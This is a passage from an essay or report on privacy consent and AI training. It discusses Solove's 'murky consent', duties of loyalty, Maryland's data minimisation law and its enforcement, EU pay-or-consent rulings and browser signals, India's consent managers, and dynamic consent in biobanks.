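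These examples support somewhat different conclusions. If the actor agreed only to audiobooks, a political endorsement goes beyond that consent. This is a reason to enforce the limit through firm restrictions on the company, but it does not show that the original consent was meaningless. Narrowing later choices is not enough to make the autonomy trap distinctive, since many free choices do this, such as signing a five-year lease. Borrowers are worse off than tenants because they cannot see what they are giving up, so their case relies on the argument from unforeseeability again.

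### How murky consent works

Solove agrees that meaningful consent is rare but does not want to abolish consent. He argues that if the law overrode every flawed consent, the government would have to manage nearly every use of personal data, and people who gladly trade their location for some benefit could no longer do so. Murky consent is his attempt to allow such choices while reducing what companies gain from them.

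He starts with the effect of consent, which the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd calls "moral magic" because it "turns a trespass into a dinner party". The guest and the trespasser both walk into someone's house, and only the owner's agreement distinguishes them. Her agreement has this effect because it expresses her own decision. It does so only if she knows roughly what she is agreeing to, is free from coercion and undue manipulation, and can judge the risk.

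Most privacy consent fails at least one of these conditions, yet the law usually treats consent as either present or absent, and gives the company the full benefit if it is present. Solove reasons that doubtful consent is less legitimate, so it should give the company only a weak and limited licence, which a court or regulator may later find invalid.

Most reformers want to make consent more explicit, but Solove thinks this can backfire. He says more people accepted cookies after the GDPR took effect, but mainly to get rid of the banner. This gave companies a documented "yes", which might encourage them to do more with the data. He suggests that a company relying on notice and choice knows its position is weak and may be more careful. He offers no measurements to support this, and the American trade in location data, which Maryland has tried to restrict, suggests otherwise.

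The weak licence comes with four duties that apply whatever the person clicked. One requires a company to obtain consent appropriately, using stricter methods as the risk rises. A notice may be enough for a low-risk use, while a high-risk use requires warnings that slow people down. Consent obtained by trickery is invalid at any level of risk.

The company must also avoid thwarting reasonable expectations, a duty Solove applies to AI. Under many laws, a company that wants to train algorithms on people's data can add a statement to its privacy notice or show people a box to tick, and many will accept. If people could not reasonably have expected the training, neither method would suffice for murky consent. The company would have to obtain genuine consent, which Solove thinks would be quite difficult, or find another legal ground.

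A duty of loyalty requires the company to put people's interests ahead of its own. Consent is also invalid if the use of their data creates an unreasonable risk of harm to the individual or society. Solove compares this with supermarket rules, under which shoppers may choose unhealthy food but cannot consent to buying tainted food.

If the woman with the rash clicked "continue", the company would be allowed to answer her question. It would almost certainly not be allowed to sell her diagnosis to an insurer, even if the privacy notice mentioned such sales. Training on her conversation is a harder case because expectations tend to follow practice. Once every chatbot provider trains on conversations and the press has reported it, users can hardly claim to be surprised. Solove tries to prevent this by basing reasonableness on idealised social norms, but a regulator would still have to decide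 what those norms are.

Companies will want precise rules, but Solove would refuse them because he thinks unreasonableness is best worked out case by case. He wants companies that rely on murky consent to feel as if they were walking through a minefield. In exchange, the law would spare everyone a large number of consent requests. His proposal is looser than the GDPR in that it would accept mere notice for low-risk uses, which the GDPR does not count as consent. It is stricter in that a ticked box would protect the company less.

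### Duties of loyalty

Solove took the duty of loyalty from a wider debate about fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a trustee, has power over another person's affairs and must use it in that person's interest. Clients tell lawyers things that could hurt them, and they cannot easily check a lawyer's work, so the law forbids lawyers to exploit what clients tell them.

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued that many online companies are in a position similar to a doctor's. They know a great deal about their users and invite their trust, while the users know little about the companies and cannot watch what they do. Balkin would give these companies milder duties than a doctor has, allowing them to make money from personal data but not by betraying the people who supplied it. He also made the comparison for a specifically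 American reason. The constitutional protection of free speech makes it difficult to restrict how companies use information, but American law has long restricted what professionals may do with their clients' secrets.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a broader duty in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). It would bar a company that people trust with their data from processing the data, or designing its products, in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. If the chatbot inferred that the woman sleeps badly and steered her towards a sleeping pill because the manufacturer pays for recommendations, that would be disloyal even if she had agreed to "personalised suggestions". The comparison with professionals suits chatbots rather well, since she is asking the software something she might otherwise have asked a doctor.

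One objection is that a duty of loyalty is too vague to guide anyone. Different versions of the duty can lead to different answers about whether a company may train a model on a user's identifiable conversation about her illness. She may gain slightly from a better model, while the company gains much more. If the company must put her interests first, as Solove proposes, the training is hard to defend. Under Balkin's milder duty, it may be acceptable as long as the company does not expose or exploit her.

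The word "loyalty" alone is not enough to choose between these results. To address this, Richards and Hartzog combine the general duty with more specific ones for recurring situations, such as collecting data, personalising a service and influencing what people do. Courts have also worked out the duties of trustees and company directors case by case over many years. This is a fair answer to the claim that such duties are unworkable, but it is little help to a company that has to decide this year whether it may train on health conversations.

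Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a different objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), which is that company directors already owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. If a platform makes money by keeping people online and selling advertisers access to them, serving shareholders often means acting against users. A doctor who got most of her income from advertisers would face the same conflict, and patients would be unwise to trust her. Khan and Pozen also worried that the fiduciary label would make dominant platforms look respectable without changing their business model or reducing their market power.

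Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that the law can give the duty to users priority over the duty to shareholders. Directors' obligations to shareholders do not entitle them to break the law, for example by polluting illegally to increase dividends.

This resolves the legal conflict but not the commercial one. A company that loses money by being loyal will interpret its duty as narrowly as it can, so someone outside the company has to enforce it. The temptation also depends on how the company makes money. A chatbot provider funded by subscriptions has less reason to exploit its users' attention than one funded by advertising, though both may want to use the conversations for training.

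### Maryland's limit on data collection

Strict data minimisation avoids some of this uncertainty because it depends on a narrower question, whether the company needs the data. The main working example is the Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act of 2024* (2024), which lets companies collect only the personal data that are "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide or maintain a specific product or service that the consumer requested. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' guide, *Contextualizing Maryland's New Data Privacy Act* (2025), this limit applies even if the consumer has consented. Other states typically let companies collect more for purposes they have disclosed, with consent as a fallback.

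The GDPR's data minimisation rule lets a controller collect more data if it has a lawful basis for a broader purpose. Maryland's law instead limits collection to what is necessary to provide what the consumer asked for, and a company cannot widen that limit by rewriting its own documents. Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* therefore warns companies that updating their privacy disclosures will not be enough.

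The rule for sensitive data is stricter. Companies may collect, process or share such data only where "strictly necessary" for the requested product or service, and they may not sell them. Sensitive data include health data, religious beliefs, sexual orientation, immigration status and precise location. Covington's *State Comprehensive Privacy Law Round Up* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 1 July 2026 added data from which a company infers such characteristics.

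Consent keeps one important role. The amending law, the Maryland General Assembly's *Data Privacy Act* (2026), lets companies that have the consumer's consent process personal data for a purpose incompatible with the ones they disclosed. A shop that has lawfully collected purchase histories could therefore ask its customers for permission to train a model on those histories, but not for permission to collect extra information for that purpose.

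If the woman with the rash lived in Maryland, the chatbot company could collect her message to answer it. If the message counts as health data, the company could train on it only if training were strictly necessary to provide or maintain the service she requested, even if she agreed to the training. The company could argue that training is needed to "maintain" the service because a chatbot becomes outdated without new conversations. An estimate that she is depressed would also be sensitive data, so the company could not produce one merely because it might be useful later. For health and the other listed traits, the law thus addresses aggregation and unforeseeability without expecting her to predict anything.

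However, the act leaves out much of AI training because it does not cover information that a company reasonably believes a person or the media have lawfully made available to the general public. This includes much of what developers collect from the web. According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Data Privacy in Maryland*, the act also exempts state and local government and does not protect people as employees. It generally applies only to organisations that handled the data of at least 35,000 Marylanders in the previous year. The threshold is lower for those that earn more than a fifth of their revenue from selling data.

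Maryland's statute is also vague, because it does not define "reasonably necessary and proportionate". The attorney general's office tells businesses on its website to consider what a reasonable consumer would expect them to do with the data. This test closely resembles Solove's duty to respect reasonable expectations and has the same weakness if expectations shift.

### Enforcement since October 2025

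Maryland's act took effect on 1 October 2025, but it does not apply to data processing before 1 April 2026 (Burstein and Del Priore, 2025, *Three Compliance Curve Balls to Watch Under Maryland's Comprehensive Privacy Law (MODPA)*). Until April 2027, the attorney general must consider giving a company 60 days to correct an alleged violation. After that, penalties can reach $10,000 per violation and $25,000 for each repeated one.

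Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and the legislature provided no additional staff or money to enforce it. According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *OAG Privacy Legislation Enforcement Status Report* (2025), the consumer protection division had one lawyer with the necessary expertise, who could work on privacy only part of the time, and no technologists. The office had asked for four more people as a minimum for meaningful enforcement. Connecticut's privacy unit had six lawyers and a technical expert. The Maryland office expected to carry out few or no proactive investigations, although it said that consumers seldom notice privacy violations and so seldom complain.

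Others have tried to get the state to act. Joffe-Block (2026), in *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers*, reports that twelve privacy and civil rights groups filed a complaint in August 2026. The groups accuse companies including Penlink, Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and Flock Safety of unlawfully selling Marylanders' location data, or of selling personal data to the federal immigration agency ICE. Penlink and Thomson Reuters deny breaking the law. The attorney general's office declined to comment, and Joffe-Block mentions no case the office had brought under the act.

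The complaint shows that a rule based on necessity can limit data collection even where people have no chance to consent. Some of the location data come from roadside cameras that read number plates. Drivers cannot agree or refuse when they pass one, and they have not requested any service that could make the data necessary.

Maryland also took part in a settlement over the sharing of drivers' private data, described in the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors*. The settlement is probably not a test of the minimisation rule, because General Motors said in March 2024, two years before the act applied to any processing, that it had stopped passing driving data to two data brokers.

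Congress could remove the rule before anyone has tested it properly. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General warned in *Attorney General Brown Opposes Federal Legislation That Would Weaken State Privacy Protections* (2026) that a federal bill, the SECURE Data Act, would replace Maryland's protections with weaker ones.

### The charge of paternalism

Maryland's rule can prevent a company from using data in ways a person clearly wants. A patient with a rare disease might want a chatbot company to train on her medical conversations so that future models can provide more information about her illness. The company must refuse her offer unless an exemption applies or the training is strictly necessary for the service. Defenders of individual choice can reasonably call this paternalism, because the state is overriding her decision for her own protection.

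Solove answers that the law already limits choice in this way elsewhere. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a medicine off the market if its benefits do not outweigh its risks, and every new car must meet safety standards. Patients still choose between treatments, and people may still ride motorcycles. In a footnote, he considers the more radical answer that people now have so little real control over their data that regulation might not take much of it away.

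The comparison with medicines supports minimum standards but does not show where to set them. Regulators can count a drug's side effects in trials, but they have no comparable measure of the harm from including someone's conversation in a training set, and people disagree about how much they would mind. The more radical answer may be right about someone clicking away a cookie banner, but it does not apply to the patient, who has thought about her decision.

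Murky consent would be better for the patient, because the company could accept her offer as long as the training matched what she reasonably expected, served her interests and posed no unreasonable risk. But a law that makes an exception for her must also deal with users who agree to the same thing without reading it, and companies have good reason to collect as many such agreements as they can. Maryland's rule protects these careless users but leaves the patient worse off. To avoid that trade-off, the law would need a consent procedure that can distinguish her from them.

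## The view that consent should be kept and made stronger

People who defend consent accept most of what critics say about how companies obtain it, but disagree about why it fails. They think the usual reason is that the law lets companies ask for consent badly, so the law should require them to ask properly.

### Why defenders want to keep it

Their first reason is that people want different things. The patient with a rare disease would like a company to train on her medical conversations, while the woman with the rash might hate the idea. No general standard suits both. Consent is the only one of the GDPR's six legal bases that always depends on what the person wants.

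Consent also gives her a veto. A regulator who weighs her privacy against innovation or economic growth may decide that she loses. Where the law requires consent, she can refuse without giving a reason or proving harm. Defenders can point to the position EU governments adopted in October 2026 on the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), that position would expressly let developers process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The example also shows a weakness in the argument. The veto binds companies and regulators, but lawmakers can remove it unless a constitution protects it.

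Third, defenders would attribute the evidence that consent fails to the design of cookie banners. The advertising trade site PPC Land reports a claim by the Austrian privacy group noyb that manipulative banners produce consent rates of up to 90%, although only 3 to 10% of users want companies to track them. noyb campaigns against online tracking, so its figures come from one side of the dispute, but even a much smaller gap would mean that the banners fail to record what people want. Unlike the defenders, Solove would treat such a gap as evidence that consent is largely a fiction.

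### Which terms did she agree to?

Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, replies to Solove's proposal for murky consent. She agrees with much of it but objects to letting the required method of consent vary with the risk. She finds it unclear which uses would count as high-risk. More fundamentally, she argues that a company that relies on consent to justify a practice should obtain it properly at every level of risk.

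Her standard comes from contract law, where Solove thought there was no answer to be found. In *Berkson v. Gogo*, an American federal court had to decide whether customers of an in-flight internet company had accepted terms that included a mandatory arbitration clause. The judge thought courts had been guessing about what internet users understand. Until someone produced evidence, companies should have to prove which terms a customer had agreed to. The court set out four questions, which Elvy adapts to privacy policies:

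- Did the person realise that using the service would make her subject to a privacy policy?
- Did the design of the site make the policy's terms readily available?
- Did the act of agreeing, such as clicking a button, obscure important terms, for example on secondary use?
- Did the company draw her attention to terms that change what a reasonable consumer would expect?

Under this test, a person can consent to some parts of a policy and not to others. The woman with the rash may have agreed to let the company store her message in order to answer it, but not to let the company train a model on the message, even if the same document mentioned both. Elvy only wants to borrow the method, and does not claim that privacy policies are contracts.

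The test is easier to apply than Solove's idealised social norms, because a judge can look at the screen the customer saw. But American courts disagree about how demanding it should be. In *Meyer v. Uber*, a federal appeals court held that a reasonable user would know that clicking the registration button meant accepting the linked terms.

A larger problem is that all four questions concern whether people noticed the terms. A company could put "we use your conversations to develop our models" in large type above the button and probably pass. The woman would then know about the training but still have little idea what the models might do. Elvy accepts that consent alone cannot protect consumers, and that the law should sometimes forbid companies to use it to justify harmful practices.

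### Collection off by default

King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, argue that data protection law, even in Europe, is biased towards letting organisations collect some personal data by default. Their first proposal is to replace opt-out with opt-in, so that companies would not collect data until people agreed. They also want technical standards for expressing consent and more transparency about where AI developers get their data.

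Apple's App Tracking Transparency gives some idea of how much the default matters. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. PPC Land cites research by Kraft and colleagues (2023), who found that the share of traffic that advertisers could track fell by about 45 percentage points on average across seven EU markets.

This does not prove that the new answers express people's considered wishes, since people can refuse a prompt as carelessly as they accept one. But for AI training, a careless refusal does less damage than a careless acceptance, because the user can still agree later. If she agrees by mistake, her conversation may already have shaped a model by the time she notices.

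Opt-in also helps distinguish the patient with the rare disease from users who click without reading. If training is off by default, the service works equally well without it, and the company does not nag, someone who finds the setting and turns it on probably means to consent. But few people will do so. Those who do may differ from everyone else, so a medical model trained only on their conversations could serve other patients less well.

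Companies that want more data will look for ways to prompt users, reward them or make refusal inconvenient. An opt-in rule therefore needs a second rule limiting the pressure they may apply. King and Meinhardt also say that individual rights cannot deal with the harms that large-scale data collection causes to society.

### When refusing costs money

The leading European judgment on such pressure is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which arose from the German competition authority's 2019 decision against Facebook. The EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but that its dominance may leave users without a free choice and is an important factor in deciding whether they had one. The company has to prove that users consented freely.

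The court also required that users be able to refuse separately particular uses of their data that are not necessary for the service, without having to give up the service. The company must offer an equivalent alternative to users who refuse, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

That phrase started a dispute over "pay or consent". In November 2023, Meta offered European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between accepting personalised advertising and paying €9.99 a month on the web, or €12.99 on a phone. In *Opinion 08/2024*, the European Data Protection Board concluded that large platforms will in most cases fail to obtain valid consent if they offer only these two options. It said they should consider adding a third option, a free version with advertising that uses little or no personal data.

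Meta lowered its prices in November 2024 and added a free option with less personalised advertising. In April 2025, the European Commission fined it €200 million under the Digital Markets Act over the earlier, two-option version. The Act requires the largest platforms to offer a less personalised but equivalent service to people who refuse to let their data be combined. In December 2025, the Commission announced that Meta had committed to offer users a clearer choice from January 2026 between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less for less personalised advertising.

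European newspapers used the model before Meta did, and they have a better argument for it because readers who dislike the terms can usually find the news elsewhere and the papers have to pay their journalists. An Austrian court still ruled against the newspaper *Der Standard* in 2025 because its readers had to accept or reject all the purposes together.

A chatbot company could try something similar by training on free users' conversations but not subscribers'. The judgment does not rule out a fee, but the company would have to explain why one was necessary. Advertising funds a free service directly, whereas one conversation among millions adds very little to a model, so it is harder to argue that each user who refuses should make up for lost income. A fee also makes it harder for people with less money to refuse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that consent respects everyone as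 a decision-maker.

### One signal for every site

Even fair consent questions become tiring when every website asks them. Browser signals let people answer once. One such signal, Global Privacy Control, is a single value that a browser sends with each request for a web page. It is legally binding in several US jurisdictions (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*).

In California, companies must treat the signal as a request not to sell a person's data or share it for advertising across sites. The state's attorney general reached a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora in 2022, partly because the company had ignored such signals. From January 2027, a California law will require browsers to offer such a signal.

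The signal makes the American opt-out much easier to use but does not make it consent, since companies may still sell the data of people who never switch the signal on. It also does little to limit AI training, because a chatbot company that trains its own model on its users' conversations is neither selling the data nor sharing them for advertising.

The European Commission proposed a broader signal in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. Its Article 88b would have let people give or refuse consent through their browser or the EU's digital identity wallet. Websites would have had to respect these choices after two years, and browser makers, except smaller ones, would have had to support the signals after four. Media companies would have been exempt, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, called the signals one of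 the package's few positive measures for consumers.

The advertising industry lobbied against the article. PPC Land reports that a consultancy working for Google estimated that browser-level consent would reduce consent rates by at least 60 to 65% and cost European businesses €40 to 50 billion a year in revenue from advertising. noyb objected that the study assumed a central switch that turned everything off, whereas the Commission had proposed choices for each website and purpose.

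If the forecast is roughly right, it also supports the defenders of consent. It implies that companies would lose most of the agreement they now collect if people could easily refuse once. That loss might be bad for advertisers, but it gives little reason to believe that users agreed willingly.

*Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reported in June that EU governments wanted to delete the article after intensive lobbying. noyb named Germany, France and Poland among those that had pushed for the deletion. In September, nineteen organisations, businesses and academics asked for the article to be restored. The governments left it out of the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification.

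The EU Council's position keeps cookie banners but changes the rules for them. Users would have to be able to refuse with one click, and a website would then have to wait at least four months before asking again for the same purpose. The Commission had proposed six months. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) lists six purposes that would need no consent, including measuring advertising that depends only on the page someone is reading. Fewer banners would therefore appear, partly because fewer purposes would need consent. None of this is law yet. According to KIberblick, the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and it could still try to restore the signal.

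Under the GDPR, consent has to be specific and informed, but a refusal does not. A signal can therefore refuse all tracking by anyone, but it can't give valid consent to everything at once. The GDPR's recitals allow people to consent by choosing technical settings, so a more detailed signal might express valid consent. Researchers in Vienna and groups including noyb developed one called Advanced Data Protection Control, which lets users agree to particular purposes and particular companies. But a more detailed signal also requires users to make more choices, which is the problem it was supposed to solve.

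Browser makers would also have considerable power over the result, because they choose the default and the wording. Google makes the most popular browser and earns most of its money from advertising. A company without a large advertising business can cause concern too. In March 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it implemented its tracking prompts, which the authority said unfairly burdened other app publishers.

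### India's consent managers

India's data protection law relies more heavily on consent than the EU's does. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows personal data to be processed only with consent or for one of the "legitimate uses" it lists, such as medical emergencies, state benefits and certain employment purposes. The list has no equivalent of the GDPR's legitimate interest, so a company cannot justify training an AI model on personal data by arguing that its interests outweigh those of the people concerned.

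Under the act, consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and it covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. The act gives the example of a telemedicine app that asks for access to a user's phone contacts. Even if the user agrees, her consent does not cover the contacts, because the app does not need them to provide telemedicine.

If the woman with the rash lived in India, the chatbot company could probably answer her without formal consent, because one legitimate use covers data that people volunteer for a specified purpose. Training is a different purpose and would normally need her consent. Because that consent must be "unconditional", the company probably could not refuse to answer her unless she agreed to training, although the courts have yet to settle this. India's necessity rule would help her less than Maryland's, because a company that openly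 names training as a purpose can argue that it needs conversations for that.

The act also has large exemptions that AI developers can use. It does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone had a legal duty to publish. A developer may use what a blogger writes about her own illness, but not necessarily what her cousin posts about it, and software that copies millions of web pages cannot easily tell the two apart. Another exemption covers research and statistics, provided that the work meets government standards and nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person, which gives developers an incentive to describe training as research.

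To make all this consent manageable, the act creates consent managers, companies through which people can give, review and withdraw consent to many organisations in one place. They must register with India's Data Protection Board and are accountable to the people who use them. Under rules issued in November 2025, they have a fiduciary duty to those people, must avoid conflicts of interest with the companies that want the data, and must be unable to read the data that pass through their systems. The rules let consent managers register from November 2026 and gave other companies until May 2027 to meet most of their obligations.

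India has tried a similar arrangement in finance, where licensed "account aggregators" pass encrypted bank records to lenders with the customer's permission. Consent is relatively easy there because the borrower knows which lender wants the records, why, and roughly what she will get in return. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat the consent manager as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people with competing interests. One problem is who pays the consent manager. If companies do, it may want to please them even with a legal duty to the user, and if users have to pay, many will not sign up.

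A consent manager can also only pass on the request it receives. If a developer asks to use conversations "to improve AI models", a dashboard makes the request easier to find and consent easier to withdraw, but the request is no more informative.

### Software that advises or decides

A software agent could read consent requests and answer them for the user. Engineers tried a simple version more than twenty years ago with the Platform for Privacy Preferences, a standard for privacy policies that browsers could read. The browser compared a site's policy with the user's settings and could block its cookies. This relied on websites to describe their privacy practices accurately. In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) checked the short policies of 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176. Some sites had posted meaningless codes that stopped Internet Explorer from blocking their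 cookies.

Language models remove one obstacle to informed consent, because they can read ordinary privacy policies. But they cannot discover what a vague policy leaves out, and a website could include text designed to mislead them. The company behind a chatbot may also want the user's data. For example, a user might well ask her chatbot to manage her privacy settings, including the one that lets the company train on her conversations.

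There is some evidence that people like this kind of help. In *Follow My Recommendations*, Liu and colleagues (2016) tested an assistant that suggested permission settings for phone apps. Participants accepted 78.7% of its suggestions and later changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted on its advice, despite daily reminders to review them. The assistant may have predicted their wishes well, or they may have trusted it without much thought, in which case their consent would be only as good as the assistant.

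In *From Defense to Advocacy*, Wei, Carney and colleagues (2026) propose "Privacy Advocacy Agents" that would advise a user on what others could infer from her data but leave decisions to her. The agent would run on her device. One part would play an attacker who asks questions about her, and another would try to answer them from what she has shared or is about to share. The agent would then warn her about the result, and she could withhold something, add information to correct a false impression, or carry on.

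Before the woman with the rash sends her message, the agent might point out that it hints at depression. She would then be deciding whether she wants a company to model her as possibly depressed, rather than whether to share a message. This addresses inferred data more directly than any of the other repairs, but she may not welcome speculation about her mental health from her phone at two in the morning.

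Wei and colleagues describe a concept and have not tested a working system. They acknowledge that it could start an arms race between users and companies, favour people with better digital skills, and give users false confidence. False confidence seems the most serious risk to anyone who hopes to improve consent this way. The agent can simulate only the questions its attacker generates, and it has no information about what other data the company holds. A user who sees no warning might conclude that sharing is safe.

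European law is unclear on when an agent's "yes" would count as its user's consent. The GDPR requires an indication of the data subject's own wishes. An instruction such as "let universities use my messages for lupus research" might be specific enough if the agent follows it faithfully and the user receives the required information. "Agree to whatever I would probably accept" seems a much weaker basis for consent, because the user would not know what she had agreed to, or even that the agent had agreed to anything.

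### Uses nobody can yet describe

Most of these repairs improve people's ability to refuse more than their ability to agree. This matters for unforeseen uses, because people do not need to foresee a use to refuse it. If the woman keeps her conversation out of the training data, she also keeps it out of every model the company might build from that data, including those nobody has thought of. Opt-in defaults and one-click refusal therefore offer more protection than the argument from unforeseeability suggests. But they do not prevent a company from using a model trained on other people's data to estimate her mood from the few messages it needs to answer her.

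People who would like to agree gain much less. The patient with the rare disease can agree to research on her illness if someone asks her, and an agent with her standing instructions could even approve a study that nobody had planned when she wrote them. The agent could do this only because the researchers can say what they are studying. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot be as specific about how the model will be used, so the patient and her agent have little to assess. The developer could limit itself to the uses it can name now, or ask her again when a new one appears, as in dynamic consent.

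## Dynamic consent, and withdrawing data from a trained model

Dynamic consent lets people use an online interface to learn about new uses of their data, agree to or refuse them, and change their choices over time. Medical researchers developed it for biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health records for studies that nobody has planned yet. Biobanks therefore cannot describe every future study to donors when they give their samples. They faced this problem well before the developers of general-purpose AI did.

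### Why biobanks wanted a new kind of consent

Medical research traditionally uses specific consent, in which a person agrees to a single study after hearing about its purpose, methods and risks. A biobank that did this would have to trace thousands of donors for each new project, and many would have moved or would not reply. Most biobanks therefore ask for broad consent, in which donors agree once to a wide range of future research under stated rules, and a committee later decides whether each study fits. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis*, a 2026 review of biobank guidelines, describes broad consent as still the international default and dynamic consent as mostly limited to pilot projects.

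Broad consent can fail when the law changes. Sweden's data inspection board suspended the work of the biobank LifeGene after it had already recruited many people, because the board thought the consent forms did not describe the research well enough to satisfy forthcoming rules (Budin-Ljøsne, Teare et al., *Dynamic Consent*, 2017). Donors may also object to uses they never had in mind. UK Biobank faced controversy in 2024 and 2025 after its data reached research connected with insurance and embryo screening.

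Tiered consent gives people a fixed list of options to accept or decline. *Whole genome sequencing in (recurrent) glioblastoma*, a paper on brain tumour research, gives the example of grouping genetic findings into packages, so that a patient could ask to hear about treatable conditions but not untreatable ones.

Meta consent lets people choose how they are asked for consent. For each type of data or research, a person can choose specific consent, broad consent, blanket consent or blanket refusal. She might let public researchers use her medical records freely but require every company to ask. *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (Ploug and Holm, 2017) argues that this would reduce the number of requests, so people would be less likely to answer them out of habit.

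*Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) sets out the general model. Kaye and colleagues wanted a person's preferences to travel with her data in machine-readable form, so that anyone who received the data would also receive the limits on its use. They also wanted people to be able to withdraw from one kind of research without leaving the biobank. Critics feared endless requests, but Kaye and colleagues replied that a participant could use the interface to give broad consent and ask to hear nothing more. Dynamic consent is therefore a way to manage any of the other kinds of consent.

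| Model | What the person is asked | When | What happens to a new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Whether to join one described study | Before that study | Researchers ask again |
| Broad | Whether to allow a wide field of research under stated rules | Once, at enrolment | A committee decides whether it fits |
| Tiered | Which options on a fixed list to allow | Usually once, at enrolment | It goes ahead if it falls under an option she chose |
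| Meta | How she wants to be asked about each type of data or research | At the start, with regular reminders to review her answers | Researchers ask her, go ahead or stay away, as she chose |
| Dynamic | Any of these questions, through an interface that stays open | At enrolment and whenever a study or her mind changes | She can hear about it and decide, or let her stored preferences decide |

Ploug and Holm tested meta consent by inviting 1,000 Danish adults to set their consent preferences in a phone app, and 221 did so. Half of them finished in under four and a half minutes. For their electronic patient records, 41% wanted researchers to ask every time and another 41% were willing to allow everything. For private commercial research, 62% wanted to be asked every time and only 15% would always allow it. Hardly anyone refused research altogether. More than three quarters said the choices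 were easy to understand, but Ploug and Holm did not test whether they had understood them. People who set their preferences in such an app may also care more about the subject than those who ignore the invitation.

### How a working system operates

CTRL, pronounced "control", is an Australian web application for people who take part in genetic research. Haas, Teare and colleagues (2021) describe it in *'CTRL'*. Patients first agree to join a study, usually at an appointment with a genetic counsellor. They then receive an email with a study number and create an account. A three-minute animation explains dynamic consent, and four further steps cover the genetic test, the research, the results they want to receive and the future sharing of their data.

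In the last step, participants set the preferences that the system stores. They choose which organisations may use their data (universities, not-for-profit bodies, governments or companies) and for what types of research. They can answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", and the system treats "not sure" as a refusal. The designers considered letting people choose separate research types for each organisation, but decided this would be too complicated. The answers correspond to an international set of codes for permitted data uses, so a computer can check them against a researcher's request.

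When scientists ask for data, an access committee first reviews their project. Participants who asked for alerts receive an email when the study team shares their data. Participants can log in at any time and change their answers. CTRL sends the study team a daily list of changes, copies urgent ones into the main study database and keeps the full history, so the team can check what a person had agreed to on a given date.

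Withdrawal works only for data that the biobank still controls. In RUDY, a British study of rare diseases, researchers stop making the affected data or samples available but do not destroy them, and withdrawal does not affect data they have already anonymised. The CTRL team also acknowledges that nobody can retrieve data already shared with other researchers. It suggests letting scientists analyse data inside an online database without downloading them, which would make later withdrawal more effective.

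### How many people use it, and how often they change their minds

In the first evaluation of CTRL, only 91 of 600 people in a heart disease project registered (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of CTRL*). Registration was an extra step after they had already consented, which probably discouraged many. Nobody returned to change an answer between March 2020 and July 2022. The team emailed 50 participants to say it had shared their data, and none logged back in.

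A much larger Australian project, which offered couples genetic screening to see whether they were likely to have a child with a serious inherited condition, used an extended version of the software. *Individuals' preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 18,212 participants. Only 23.5% answered the detailed questions about future research, and the others gave broad consent on a different page.

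The design of the website explains much of this result, so it does not show that three quarters of people prefer broad consent. Most participants could see the questions only by opening an optional page from a dashboard, and 91% of those who left the questions unanswered had never opened it. Another 86 people, mostly those who had technical trouble with the website, used a version that showed everyone the questions during enrolment, and 87% of them answered. That group was small and not chosen at random, but the gap in response rates is large enough to take seriously.

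Of those who did answer, about 78% would let universities use their data, 59% would let governments and 34% would let companies. Almost 58% wanted a notice every time someone shared their information.

282 people made 1,785 changes to their answers. Among website users, about 61% of the changes came within an hour of the first answer, so many were probably corrections during the same visit. Later changes tended to follow events. In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people made 202 changes, and after an email warned that the website would close, 43 people made 219. People thus seem more likely to review their choices when reminded of them.

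The CHRIS study in South Tyrol, in northern Italy, has used dynamic consent since 2011. An Italian privacy code of 2003 had required renewed consent for new studies, which would have made a long-running project very expensive. *The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study* explains that participants receive a brochure at home, watch a nine-minute film at the study centre, ask an assistant questions and then fill in the online form. Some answers are compulsory to take part, while others, such as whether to share data with outside researchers, are optional and can be changed.

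Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022), in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*, report that only 22 of 13,393 participants changed a choice between 2011 and 2018. More than 98% agreed to each form of data sharing. These figures suggest that offering choices need not deprive researchers of data, at least in a local health study with staff who speak the dialect. They are weaker evidence of whether people made use of their continuing control, because participants may have remained content or forgotten that they could change anything.

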